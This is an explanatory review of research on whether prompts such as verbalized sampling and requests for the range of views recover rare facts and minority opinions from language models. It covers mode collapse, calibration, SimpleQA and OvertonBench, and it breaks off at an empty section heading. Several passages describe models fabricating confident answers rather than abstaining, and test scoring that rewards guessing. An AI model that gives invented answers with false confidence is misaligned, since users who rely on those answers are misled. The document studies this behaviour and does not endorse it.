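# Can prompting recover rare knowledge and minority views from a language model, or does it increase confident fabrication?

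## What is being asked: rare facts, minority views and invented content

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to give common answers. A model asked for a famous physicist usually offers Einstein. To get less familiar answers, people ask for ten answers instead of one, for the full range of opinion, or for the view of a particular group. An instruction meant to draw out content that the model does not give by default is an *elicitation prompt*. It can bring out true but obscure facts and positions that real people hold, but it can also bring out things that the model has made up. Researchers have measured both effects, though seldom on the same answers.

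### Why common answers win

In the first stage of training, developers have the model predict each word in a very large collection of text from the words before it, and adjust the model to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its successive words. The resulting model, called a *base model*, is therefore a probability distribution over texts. A reply is one draw from this distribution, so the most probable replies come up most often.

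The text itself is lopsided. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe a steep power law: a little knowledge recurs constantly and most of it appears infrequently. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured what this does to recall. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, checked the results against bibliographic databases, and scored each reference from 0 to 1 for correct details and relevance. For 16 models of between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the scores roughly followed

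quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Scores are higher for bigger models and for well-covered topics. The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation. The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. This is a correlation, and S is only a stand-in for the training text, which the researchers could not inspect. Still, 37 of the 38 models scored higher on well-covered topics.

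A database with no entry returns nothing. A language model usually returns something, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain why. A base model that has absorbed thousands of sentences about birthdays will complete "was born on" with a date, whether or not that person's birthday ever occurred in its training text. For facts that follow no pattern, so that nobody could work them out from other facts, they prove that

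error rate ≳ share of training facts that appear exactly once

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and a model fitted to the sample has to spread its probability over guesses about them. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a national capital wrong, since capitals appear often. The proof assumes that the training text has no errors and that the model is *calibrated*, meaning its probabilities roughly match how often things occur. The proof does not imply that every finished chatbot must make errors. The same researchers point out that a program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never be wrong.

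### What post-training changes

A base model continues text. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant, typically in three steps. Developers first fine-tune it on example answers, then train it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and finally reward it for good results, such as correct solutions to math problems. This improves the answers a great deal, but it also tends to make them more alike. This narrowing to a few typical answers is usually called *mode collapse*.

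Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after every training stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In the version trained to write out its reasoning before answering, training on example answers removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and 38% remained at the end. The version that answers directly lost 38% at that stage and another 23% from training on paired comparisons, and finished with 34%. On a set of prompts about contested values, the reasoning version lost 78%.

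Some of that loss is welcome, because wrong answers also add variety. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss due to fewer errors from the loss of variety among correct answers. Lost variety among correct answers made up 83% of the drop on an instruction-following test and under 10% on one coding test. Contested questions have no answer key, so nobody can separate the two there. The measure also doesn't identify which perspectives were lost, so it can't be used to check whether minority views were among them.

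*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that larger base models in the Qwen and Llama families give more varied output than smaller ones, but less varied output after post-training. One proposed cause of this loss of variety is that human raters prefer text that feels familiar. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) summarizes work reporting that training on preferences can also amplify the dominant ones. The loss is not inevitable, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found models that were too varied compared with the target text, and further fine-tuning brought them closer to it. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, found that the diversity of models' claims rose over three years but remained below that of ordinary web search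 results.

Post-training could also teach a model to admit ignorance. *Abstention*, answering "I don't know" instead of guessing, is often the right reply to a question about an obscure matter, but the way developers score models discourages it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability q of being right then scores q on average, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, a guess scores q − (1 − q)L on average, which beats abstaining only when q is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is one half for a penalty of 1 and three quarters for a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. On a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher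 accuracy than its GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini was wrong more than three quarters of the time and GPT-5-mini, which often abstained, made far fewer errors.

Telling a model not to guess does not reliably stop it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of that work, asked DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

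### Three things that "rare" can mean

A *rare fact* is a true statement that rarely appears in the text a model was trained on, such as a date of death printed in one local obituary or the title of a little-cited dissertation. Checking a model's answer may take work, but the answer is either right or wrong as a matter of fact.

A *minority view* is a position that some people really hold but most in the relevant population do not. A description of such a view can be accurate even if the view is false. For example, historians generally attribute the Black Death, the epidemic that struck Europe in the 1340s, to plague, a bacterial disease. In 1984 the zoologist Graham Twigg argued for anthrax, and in 2001 Susan Scott and Christopher Duncan argued for a virus. Scientists have since recovered DNA of the plague bacterium from victims' remains, so the anthrax theory is almost certainly false,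 but a model's statement that Twigg held it is still correct. Checking who held a view, and how many others did, requires publications, surveys or other records of opinion. The population also matters, because a position can be marginal among historians but popular with the public.

Some real views, and valid answers generally, also *rarely appear in the model's output*. How rarely a view appears may have little to do with how many people hold it. Few people believe the moon landings were faked, but a lot has been written about the claim, and a model can easily describe it. Conversely, most people in a country whose language supplies little training text may share an opinion that rarely comes up in a model's answers. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) adds that a reply can include one item from each of three groups and still leave out most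 of what those groups know. Counting the groups in an answer is therefore a poor substitute for checking its content.

### What an elicitation prompt can produce

Suppose a student asks a model, "What minority positions have scholars taken on the disease behind the Black Death, and who held them?" These are the possible results.

| Result | What the reply might contain |
|---|---|
| Recovery | The anthrax theory, credited to Twigg |
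| Omission | The anthrax theory, with no mention of the virus theory |
| Abstention | A statement that the model does not know of any such positions |
| Fabrication | A "Padua school" that blamed smallpox, with a monograph from 1974, all of it invented |
| Real view, wrong people | The virus theory credited to Twigg, or anthrax presented as the usual opinion of French medievalists |

One reply can mix several of these, which makes elicitation hard to judge. Suppose the student's teacher has a list of only the two real theories. A model that names only anthrax has covered half the list and invented nothing. A model that names both theories and invents three more has covered the whole list, but three fifths of its answer is false. The second reply looks more learned, but it may well be less useful if the student cannot tell the real theories from the invented ones.

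Crediting a real view to the wrong people is, strictly, a kind of fabrication, but it deserves its own row because the student who looks up the virus theory will find that it exists and may stop checking. Smith and colleagues found a similar problem with scholarly references, where models often retrieve a real paper but get details wrong, such as the year or an author. The smallest models made cruder errors. Eight of the nine political science references from a one-billion-parameter Llama model were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

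Researchers mostly call invented content *hallucination*, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines as plausible but false statements. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) distinguish claims that contradict a known fact, such as that Jeddah is the capital of Saudi Arabia, from claims with no basis in reality, such as that a Sarah Collins traveled to Mars in 2022. *Fabrication* here covers both, as well as nonexistent sources and views attributed to people who do not hold them. It is *confident fabrication* when the reply gives no sign of doubt, such as a hedge or a low stated probability. A student warned that the Padua school may not exist can treat it as a lead to check, but without the warning it is likely to end up in the student's essay. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a different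 wrong answer instead of abstaining: a statistical term, an investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

### Why a missing answer proves little

The model may have a record of the virus theory even if its first reply to the student omits it. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) treats a model as a branching tree of every text it could produce, with a probability on each branch. The familiar chat assistant covers only some of the paths through this tree, and a single reply is one path.

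Kirsten and colleagues show that ordinary requests miss much of what a language model contains. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but the models whose results they show gave only Euclid's across ten requests. Asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, models named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list. In a wider test covering several professions, the researchers repeatedly asked for new names, excluding those already given. With ten responses from each method, every model produced more distinct valid names this way than when the original request was simply repeated. In the most extreme case, the default answers showed about a hundredth of the variety that probing recovered.

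However, 22% of the probing rounds added no new valid name, mostly because the model repeated one that the prompt had excluded. Some models also gave many invalid names, with a reported rate of 71% for Qwen 2.5. Even a determined search that finds nothing can't show whether the content is absent or just hard to retrieve. Tests that separate storage from recall support this distinction. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models store rare facts nearly as often as popular ones but have more trouble producing them.

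The opposite inference is no safer, because a model that produces enough names or dates will sometimes get one right by luck. The tree of possible texts contains both the Padua school and Twigg. A correct item in a long list is good evidence of recovery only if the rest of the list is mostly correct too.

Researchers have tried several kinds of elicitation prompt. Some ask for several answers at once, occasionally with a probability for each. Others ask for the whole range of views on a contested question, or tell the model to answer as a member of a given group. Others let the model *think*, or generate text for itself before its final answer. Some researchers ask directly about obscure matters, including things that do not exist. Nonexistent things are useful because researchers know the correct reply in advance. *PhantomBench* (2026) uses invented concepts for this reason, and its results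 suggest that models treat them much as they treat real but rare ones.

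## Asking for several answers with their probabilities

One of the simplest elicitation prompts asks the model for several answers, with a probability for each. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The full prompt asks for five responses sampled at random from the full distribution, each with a numeric probability. Another version asks only for responses from the tails of the distribution, with probabilities below 0.10. Anyone with a chatbot can try the method, because it needs no retraining or access to the model's internals.

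When the researchers asked a model five times for a joke about cars, it made the same pun every time, about a tire that ran over a fork in the road. With verbalized sampling, it gave five different jokes, including one about a Jedi who drives a Toy-Yoda.

### How a taste for familiar text narrows the answers

Zhang and colleagues based the method on an explanation of mode collapse. The explanation starts from the psychological finding that people tend to like what is familiar and that they judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better. Raters who compare a model's answers probably share this *typicality bias*, so they will sometimes choose the more familiar of two equally good answers.

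Developers use the raters' choices to fit a *reward*, a score that predicts which answer a rater would prefer. Zhang and colleagues split this score into parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and r_true is the answer's true quality. π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives to the answer, which stands in for how typical it is. α is the weight that raters put on typicality, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

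To check that α is above zero, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer that a base model found more probable also got the higher helpfulness rating. It tended to. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and an increase of one standard deviation in typicality raised an answer's odds of winning by 42% to 47%. In four more preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one about 54% to 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. (In one of those four, GPT-4 did the rating, so the bias there is not strictly a human one.)

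This is decent evidence that familiar text is preferred more often, but it doesn't show why. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and well-written text may also be more probable. The size of α is also uncertain, because the researchers estimated it from the average log-probability per *token* (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The estimate therefore can't be used in the formula directly.

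The next step is training. Developers look for a new distribution π that earns a high reward without moving too far from the base model, and a common way to write this goal is

maximize: average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The number β sets the penalty for moving away. This problem has a known exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β):

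π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Now put the three-part reward into this formula. The noise ε(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The typicality term becomes exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is just π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combined with the π_ref already there, this gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

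Since γ is above 1 whenever α is above zero, the trained model is a sharpened version of the base model. Suppose a base model, when asked for a famous physicist, names Einstein 60% of the time, Marie Curie 30% and Chien-Shiung Wu 10%, and that all three answers are equally good. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, then γ is 3, so each probability is cubed and the results are scaled to add to 1.

| Answer | Base model | Cubed | Trained model |
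|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | 0.60 | 0.216 | 88.5% |
| Curie | 0.30 | 0.027 | 11.1% |
| Wu | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.4% |

Someone who asks the base model ten times has a 65% chance of seeing Wu's name at least once, compared with about 4% for the trained model. Her name is still the trained model's third most likely answer, but the model almost never gives it in response to an ordinary request.

The derivation covers only preference training, which may not cause most of the loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues measured diversity on a poem-writing task in Tulu 3, an open model with published copies from each training stage. The base model scored 45.4%. After training on example answers, the score for ordinary requests was 20.8%, and preference training then lowered it to 10.8%. The larger drop came before preference training, in line with what Karouzos and colleagues found in Olmo 3, so typicality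 bias in preference data can't explain it.

### Why a request for a distribution has a different typical answer

A sharpened model gives the most typical reply to each request, so changing the request changes the reply. If asked for one physicist, it answers "Einstein". If asked for five, it lists different names, because a list that repeats "Einstein" five times is not typical. A request for physicists with their probabilities calls for something closer to a table of frequencies.

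Zhang and colleagues make this precise by imagining a fully collapsed model, which always gives the same reply to a given prompt, and drawing a single answer from that reply. If the prompt requests one item, the draw always gives the base model's most likely answer. If it requests a list, each listed item is drawn equally often, because the list doesn't show which items are likelier. If it requests a distribution, each item is drawn as often as its stated probability. Suppose the base model's probabilities are 60% for Einstein, 30% for Curie and 10% for Wu. If the collapsed model states those numbers correctly, drawing by them reproduces the base model's distribution exactly. If each stated probability is off by at most some amount, the frequency of each answer is off by no more than that amount.

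The argument proves only that a reply with the right numbers could exist. The researchers say they assume that a model will write one. They tested this by asking models to name a US state and comparing the answers with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a collection of roughly 900 million web documents. RedPajama stands in for the training text of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which their developers have not published. For GPT-4.1, the divergence from the web frequencies was 14.9 with ordinary requests, 0.44 with a plain list and 0.13 with verbalized sampling. The figures for Claude 4 Sonnet were similar.

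So the stated probabilities followed the web frequencies, at least for states. But the plain list's divergence from a perfectly even distribution was 0.000, so the models listed all the states about equally often and left none out. The list lacked only the information that people write more about California than about Wyoming. That matters to a researcher who wants to simulate realistic answers, but a student who wants to see the unusual ones will read the whole list anyway and cares more about which items are in it than about their weights.

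### Gains in variety

The main experiments covered poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each. The researchers collected 30 responses per prompt, five at a time, and used a second model to turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between these lists. Verbalized sampling scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as ordinary requests.

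Human raters in a separate study also noticed the difference. For each task, 30 raters compared pairs of responses on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Ordinary request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities too seems to have increased the gain, though each task used only one model and ten topics.

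Quality sometimes fell as variety rose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings of GPT-4.1's poems fell from 68.6 to 63.7 out of 100, while its ratings of Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at about 65. A version that asks for responses in several rounds raised GPT-4.1's score slightly above its score for ordinary requests, and Gemini's well above. On the Tulu poems, verbalized sampling kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity after preference training, while ordinary requests kept less than a quarter.

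Zhang and colleagues also report that more capable models benefit more, with diversity gains 1.5 to 2 times as large for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as for their smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The detailed results support this less well than the summary suggests. On poems, the basic method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 14.8 points and Flash's by 6.2, but GPT-4.1's by only 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini's by 6.4. On stories and jokes, both larger models gained slightly less than their smaller versions. A trend based on two pairs of models and seen in one task out of three is weak evidence about other models, especially those released since.

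One experiment tested how well models could reproduce the donations real people made in an earlier study, where one volunteer had tried to persuade another to give some of a two-dollar payment to charity. The models played the person being persuaded, using a description of each real participant. The researchers measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of real and simulated donations, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1. Averaged over nine models, this gap fell from 0.39 with ordinary prompting to 0.29 with a plain list and 0.20 with the better version of verbalized sampling. Predictions for individual people hardly improved, as the average difference between each person's real and simulated donations fell only from 0.65 to 0.63.

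### Questions with many correct answers

Poems can't be factually wrong, so we can learn little about fabrication from them. A more useful test used 40 questions that each have at least 20 correct answers, such as "Name a chemical element" or "Name a country in Europe". The researchers collected 100 answers per question, 20 at a time where the method allowed it. They measured the share of the known correct answers that appeared and the share of the model's answers that were correct. These are the averages over eight models.

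| Method | Correct answers found | Model's answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 10% | 100% |
| Plain list | 64% | 96% |
| Verbalized sampling | 67% | 96% |
| Verbalized sampling in several rounds | 71% | 96% |

This is real recovery, because the models produced about six times as many correct answers with a small loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from asking for a list, which raised the share of correct answers found by 54 percentage points. Adding probabilities raised it by another 3. The version with several rounds did better, most clearly with Claude 4 Sonnet, which found 80% of the correct answers that way and 60% with a plain list.

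The 4% figure also slightly understates the share of wrong answers, because it counts repeats. A model that names oxygen five times gets credit for five correct answers. If wrong answers repeat less often than right ones, they make up more than 4% of the distinct items a reader would see.

The version that asks for improbable answers comes closest to testing rare knowledge. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to give only answers below a certain probability, and lowered that limit in steps from 0.9 to 0.01. The share of all correct answers that GPT-4.1 found rose until the limit reached about 0.1, then dropped slightly. Accuracy was highest at 0.9 and generally declined as the limit was lowered. Below 0.01 the models often returned nothing. Asking for less probable answers therefore generally reduced accuracy, even on questions about elements and countries, where every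 correct answer is in any encyclopedia. The test didn't measure how steeply accuracy would decline on subjects that few people have written about.

### Do the probabilities do the work?

The request for probabilities may be unnecessary if a plain list accounts for most of the gain. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, a paper mainly about how to choose the best model for each question. They left verbalized sampling out of their main experiments because it did about as well as, or worse than, asking the model to list all the answers it could think of.

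They used 23 simple questions with a fixed set of answers and 92 open-ended ones, such as a request for a joke. Their score is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest total possible for that number of answers. For the simple questions, it mostly measures how many of the correct answers appeared. They also tried putting the instruction either in the user's message or in the *system prompt*, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. The original method used a system prompt.

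| Questions | Model | User message: list | User message: list with probabilities | System prompt: list | System prompt: list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 100 answers | Llama 8B | 92.4% | 93.8% | 83.0% | 89.3% |
| Simple, 100 answers | GPT-4o | 92.8% | 87.2% | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| Open-ended, 200 answers | Llama 8B | 26.1% | 23.8% | 24.6% | 25.5% |
| Open-ended, 200 answers | GPT-4o | 24.8% | 19.6% | 16.9% | 17.5% |

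Adding probabilities to the request helped a little in every row when the request was in the system prompt, but hurt in three rows out of four when it was in the user's message. A plain list requested in the user's message beat the original form of verbalized sampling in all four rows. The wording and position of the request mattered at least as much as the probabilities. Liu and colleagues tested only two models, both older and weaker than Zhang and colleagues' best, and did not try the several-round version. Even so, the results fit Zhang and colleagues' figures for questions with many correct answers, where the plain list was only slightly behind.

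Liu and colleagues found that average quality was highest when they requested a single answer, and that quality fell and became more erratic as a list went on. Part of this decline may come from how they measured quality. For open-ended questions, they used scores from a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers raters prefer. Zhang and colleagues found typicality bias in preference data from the same project that produced this reward model, so the model could score a late answer lower for being unusual as well as for being bad.

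Other papers that used verbalized sampling as a tool or a point of comparison report mixed results. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) found that the several-round version produced more varied test cases for AI agents than a one-shot request did. GPT-5 gained least, so better models may not always benefit more. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) found that restoring some of the base model's original layers in a post-trained model produced more varied correct answers under the same verbalized sampling prompt. The prompt alone had evidently left some of the base model's variety unused. *DIVERGE* (2026) reports unsatisfactory results from simply combining prompts for diversity with a search of outside documents.

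*Gacha Decoding* (2026) found that models asked for several stories wrote only one sentence for each unless the prompt also set a length. The paper used the responses and discarded the probabilities, as many users would.

### Whether accuracy suffers

In *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Zhang and colleagues claim in the abstract that the method increases diversity without sacrificing factual accuracy. The evidence on accuracy comes from SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 factual questions on which Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models. SimpleQA is a good test because it covers fairly obscure facts. A typical question is in what year a New York disco called Infinity burned down.

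The researchers drew 300 questions, 30 from each of ten subject areas, and collected five answers to each. They used GPT-4.1 to compare these with the official answers, then calculated two scores. *Top@1* is the share of questions for which the answer with the highest stated probability (or the first answer, if there were no probabilities) was correct. *Pass@N*, which other researchers call pass@k, is the share for which at least one of the N answers (here five) was correct.

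| Method | Top answer correct | At least one of five correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 31.0% | 43.0% |
| Ordinary request with step-by-step reasoning | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Plain list | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| Verbalized sampling | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| Verbalized sampling with step-by-step reasoning | 34.8% | 48.5% |

Neither score counts the wrong items in a list. A reply with the right year and four invented ones gets full marks on one score because it includes a correct answer, and on both if the right year has the highest probability. The results do support the narrower claim that the model's top answer was no less likely to be correct when it also had to give four others.

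The study doesn't report how many of the listed answers were wrong, but its design implies a minimum. Each SimpleQA question has one correct answer, so a list of five different answers contains at least four wrong ones. Verbalized sampling produced a correct answer for 44.8% of the questions. If the five answers always differed, at most about 9% of all listed answers were correct (44.8% divided by five), and the rest were wrong or evasive. This is partly an artifact of requesting five different answers to questions that have only one, but it means that this test could not have detected an increase in fabrication.

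The prompt also makes this harder to judge. It asked for the model's "best guesses", both for single answers and for lists, which discouraged abstention. A user who asks for five minority positions on the Black Death is not asking for guesses. Scoring SimpleQA this way can't show whether a model that knows only two positions will invent three more when asked for five, which is the most important question here.

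Verbalized sampling also helped little with obscure facts, although it multiplied the number of correct chemical elements and countries by six. On average, its five answers included the correct one only 1.8 percentage points more often than five separate ordinary answers did. Results varied widely by model. The share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 26% to 38% for Claude 4 Sonnet but fell from 60% to 50% for Qwen3-235B. Asking for less typical answers works when a model has learned many good ones, but if it never learned when the disco burned down, the extra answers are just more wrong years.

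### What the stated probabilities mean

If the model gave its invented answers low probabilities, a reader could treat the low-probability answers as leads to check. For that to work, the probability has to measure the chance that an answer is correct. The verbalized sampling prompt instead defines it as the probability of the response given the request, "relative to the full distribution", which is roughly how often the model would give that answer.

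Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, points out that Zhang and colleagues checked the stated probabilities against how often each answer occurs in text, not how often such answers turn out to be true. For a rare fact, these two measures differ completely. A model asked who has proposed a cause for the Black Death should give Twigg's anthrax theory a low probability because few texts mention it, although Twigg did propose it. The invented "Padua school" should get a low probability too. Probabilities that matched text frequencies perfectly would put both answers at the bottom of the list and would not distinguish the real one from the invented one.

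A prompt can instead ask how likely each answer is to be correct. These numbers are well calibrated if about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual measure, *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 60 of them are right, the error is 0.30. But a model can have an error of zero without helping anyone find the wrong answers, for example if it is right 60% of the time and writes "60%" beside every answer.

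Models usually overstate their confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that models correctly answered 16% to 29% of hard multiple-choice questions with ten options. Every model's stated confidence was less well calibrated than the probability it internally gave to its chosen option, with an expected calibration error 0.29 to 0.58 higher. The worst cases occurred when a model's internal probabilities were spread over many options but it still stated high confidence. The same conditions apply when people ask for rare facts. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning, a common late step in post-training, can make calibration worse.

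Calibration also depends on language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence and internal probability were about equally well calibrated on an exam in English, but in African languages the calibration error was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for internal probability. A user looking for knowledge or opinions that exist mostly in those languages therefore gets less reliable stated probabilities.

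Asking for several answers with a confidence for each sometimes improves calibration. Jhang reviews earlier experiments that compared asking GPT-4 for four candidate answers with asking for one. Its calibration was better with four on two sets of questions and worse on a third. In other work, the confidences for rival answers often added up to more than 100%, which can't be right if only one answer is correct. Jhang also had models estimate how likely everyday statements were. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one made extreme values less common in all 15 setups. The statements had no known true probabilities, so it's unclear whether the milder estimates were better.

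The SimpleQA results allow a rough check on whether the probabilities in a verbalized sampling list help identify the correct answer. When a list contained the correct answer, the answer with the highest probability was correct about 73% of the time, far more often than the 20% expected from a random pick. But when a plain list contained the correct answer, the first item was correct about 71% of the time, so the order in which a model lists its answers was nearly as informative as the probabilities. Neither helps with the 55% of verbalized sampling lists that had no correct answer, since any answer picked from them is wrong.

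## Asking for the range of views on a contested question

Users often ask a model for all the main views on a contested question, such as whether governments should limit carbon emissions. To judge the reply, researchers need to compare it with a list of views, called a *reference set*, and their judgment depends heavily on who wrote that list.

### One answer that contains every view

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines *Overton pluralism* as the aim of having a model give the whole spectrum of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it.

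The same paper describes a different aim, *distributional pluralism*, in which a model's answers match the shares of opinion in some population. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) put the carbon question to about 60 Americans. In their worked example, 49 people wanted strict rules, 8 wanted companies to be free to emit, and 3 wanted regulation that takes account of the economy. If a model matched these shares, about 49 of every 60 replies would argue for strict rules, and any one reply could leave out the other two positions. An Overton-pluralistic model would set out all three positions in every reply.

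The second kind of reply is more useful to someone looking for minority views, because they only have to ask once. But the reader can't tell that one of the three positions has 3 supporters and another has 49 unless the reply also gives numbers. Some real views also fall outside the window. The anthrax theory of the Black Death has few adherents and strong evidence against it, so a model could be fully Overton-pluralistic and never mention it.

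Post-training may already push models toward this kind of reply. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that most of the apparent loss of diversity reported in earlier work occurs for two reasons. Post-trained models leave out irrelevant and unhelpful text, and they write longer replies that combine several answers a base model would have given separately. This makes the losses that Karouzos and colleagues measured in Olmo 3 harder to interpret, because sixteen replies that all list the same three views will look nearly identical, even though each contains more views than a base model's reply that argues for only one.

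### How much of the range ordinary answers cover

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built their test, OvertonBench, from the judgments of 1,208 people in the United States. They recruited the participants through Prolific, an online service for survey participants, and chose them to resemble the country in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were political, on subjects such as tariffs and the death penalty, and 45 were about values and everyday life, such as "Is piracy theft?" Each participant took three questions. For each, they wrote their own view, then rated replies from eight models from 1 to 5 for how well the reply represented their perspective. Finally, they voted on at least ten statements that other participants had written.

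The researchers ran a clustering program on the votes to group people who agreed and disagreed with the same statements, and counted each group as one viewpoint. The political questions produced 9.6 groups on average and the others 7.1. A reply covers a viewpoint if that group gives the reply an average rating of at least 4 ("mostly represented"), and *coverage* is the share of groups that the reply covers. On the carbon question, o4-mini's reply covered only the group of 49 and Llama 4 Maverick's covered only the group of 3, so each scored one third. A weighted version of the score is the share of people covered instead of groups, which is 0.82 for o4-mini and 0.05 for Llama.

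| | Share of groups covered | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Best model, DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| A reply that covers one group (the largest, in the weighted score) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Groups covered by at least one of the eight models | 0.69 | 0.77 |

An ordinary reply therefore satisfied about two groups in five, and nearly a third of the groups found none of the eight replies satisfactory. More surprisingly, seven of the eight models scored lower in the weighted column than a reply that satisfied only the largest group, so they were failing to satisfy majorities too. Larger groups tended to give higher ratings, but the correlation was only 0.25.

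These scores don't measure what the models know. On gun control, seven of the eight models covered none of the six groups, including the 61% of participants who wanted stricter laws, yet those models can certainly state the case for stricter laws. Perhaps a person with a firm opinion doesn't feel "mostly represented" by a reply that gives half its length to the other side. If so, a low score can mean either that the model left a view out or that it stated the view too weakly for the people who hold it.

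Some of the groups are also very small. On universal basic income, DeepSeek V3 covered one of six groups, and that group was a single person (1.7% of the participants), so its coverage depended on how that person rated one reply. The figure of 0.69 for all the models together is probably too high, because a one-person group counts as covered if that person gave any of eight replies a 4.

OvertonBench measures how models do by default. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not test prompts that ask for more views, and they leave the best way of eliciting them to later experiments. They also tested three newer models on the political questions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how participants would have rated the replies. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, against 0.36 for o4-mini, so newer models had not obviously improved. The predicted scores usually rank models much as people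 do, but they can be far off for a single model. On these questions, they ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first among the original eight, while participants' own ratings ranked it seventh.

A reply that seems politically neutral doesn't necessarily cover a wide range of views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared each model's coverage with people's judgments of its slant from an earlier study. Models with higher coverage tended to look more slanted (the correlation had an absolute value of 0.41). With only seven models, this pattern could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that neutral-sounding models cover more views.

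The user's wording can also narrow the range of views. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks online discussions into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's reply covers. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed. Someone who wants to hear the other side should probably keep their own opinion out of the question.

### What an explicit request adds

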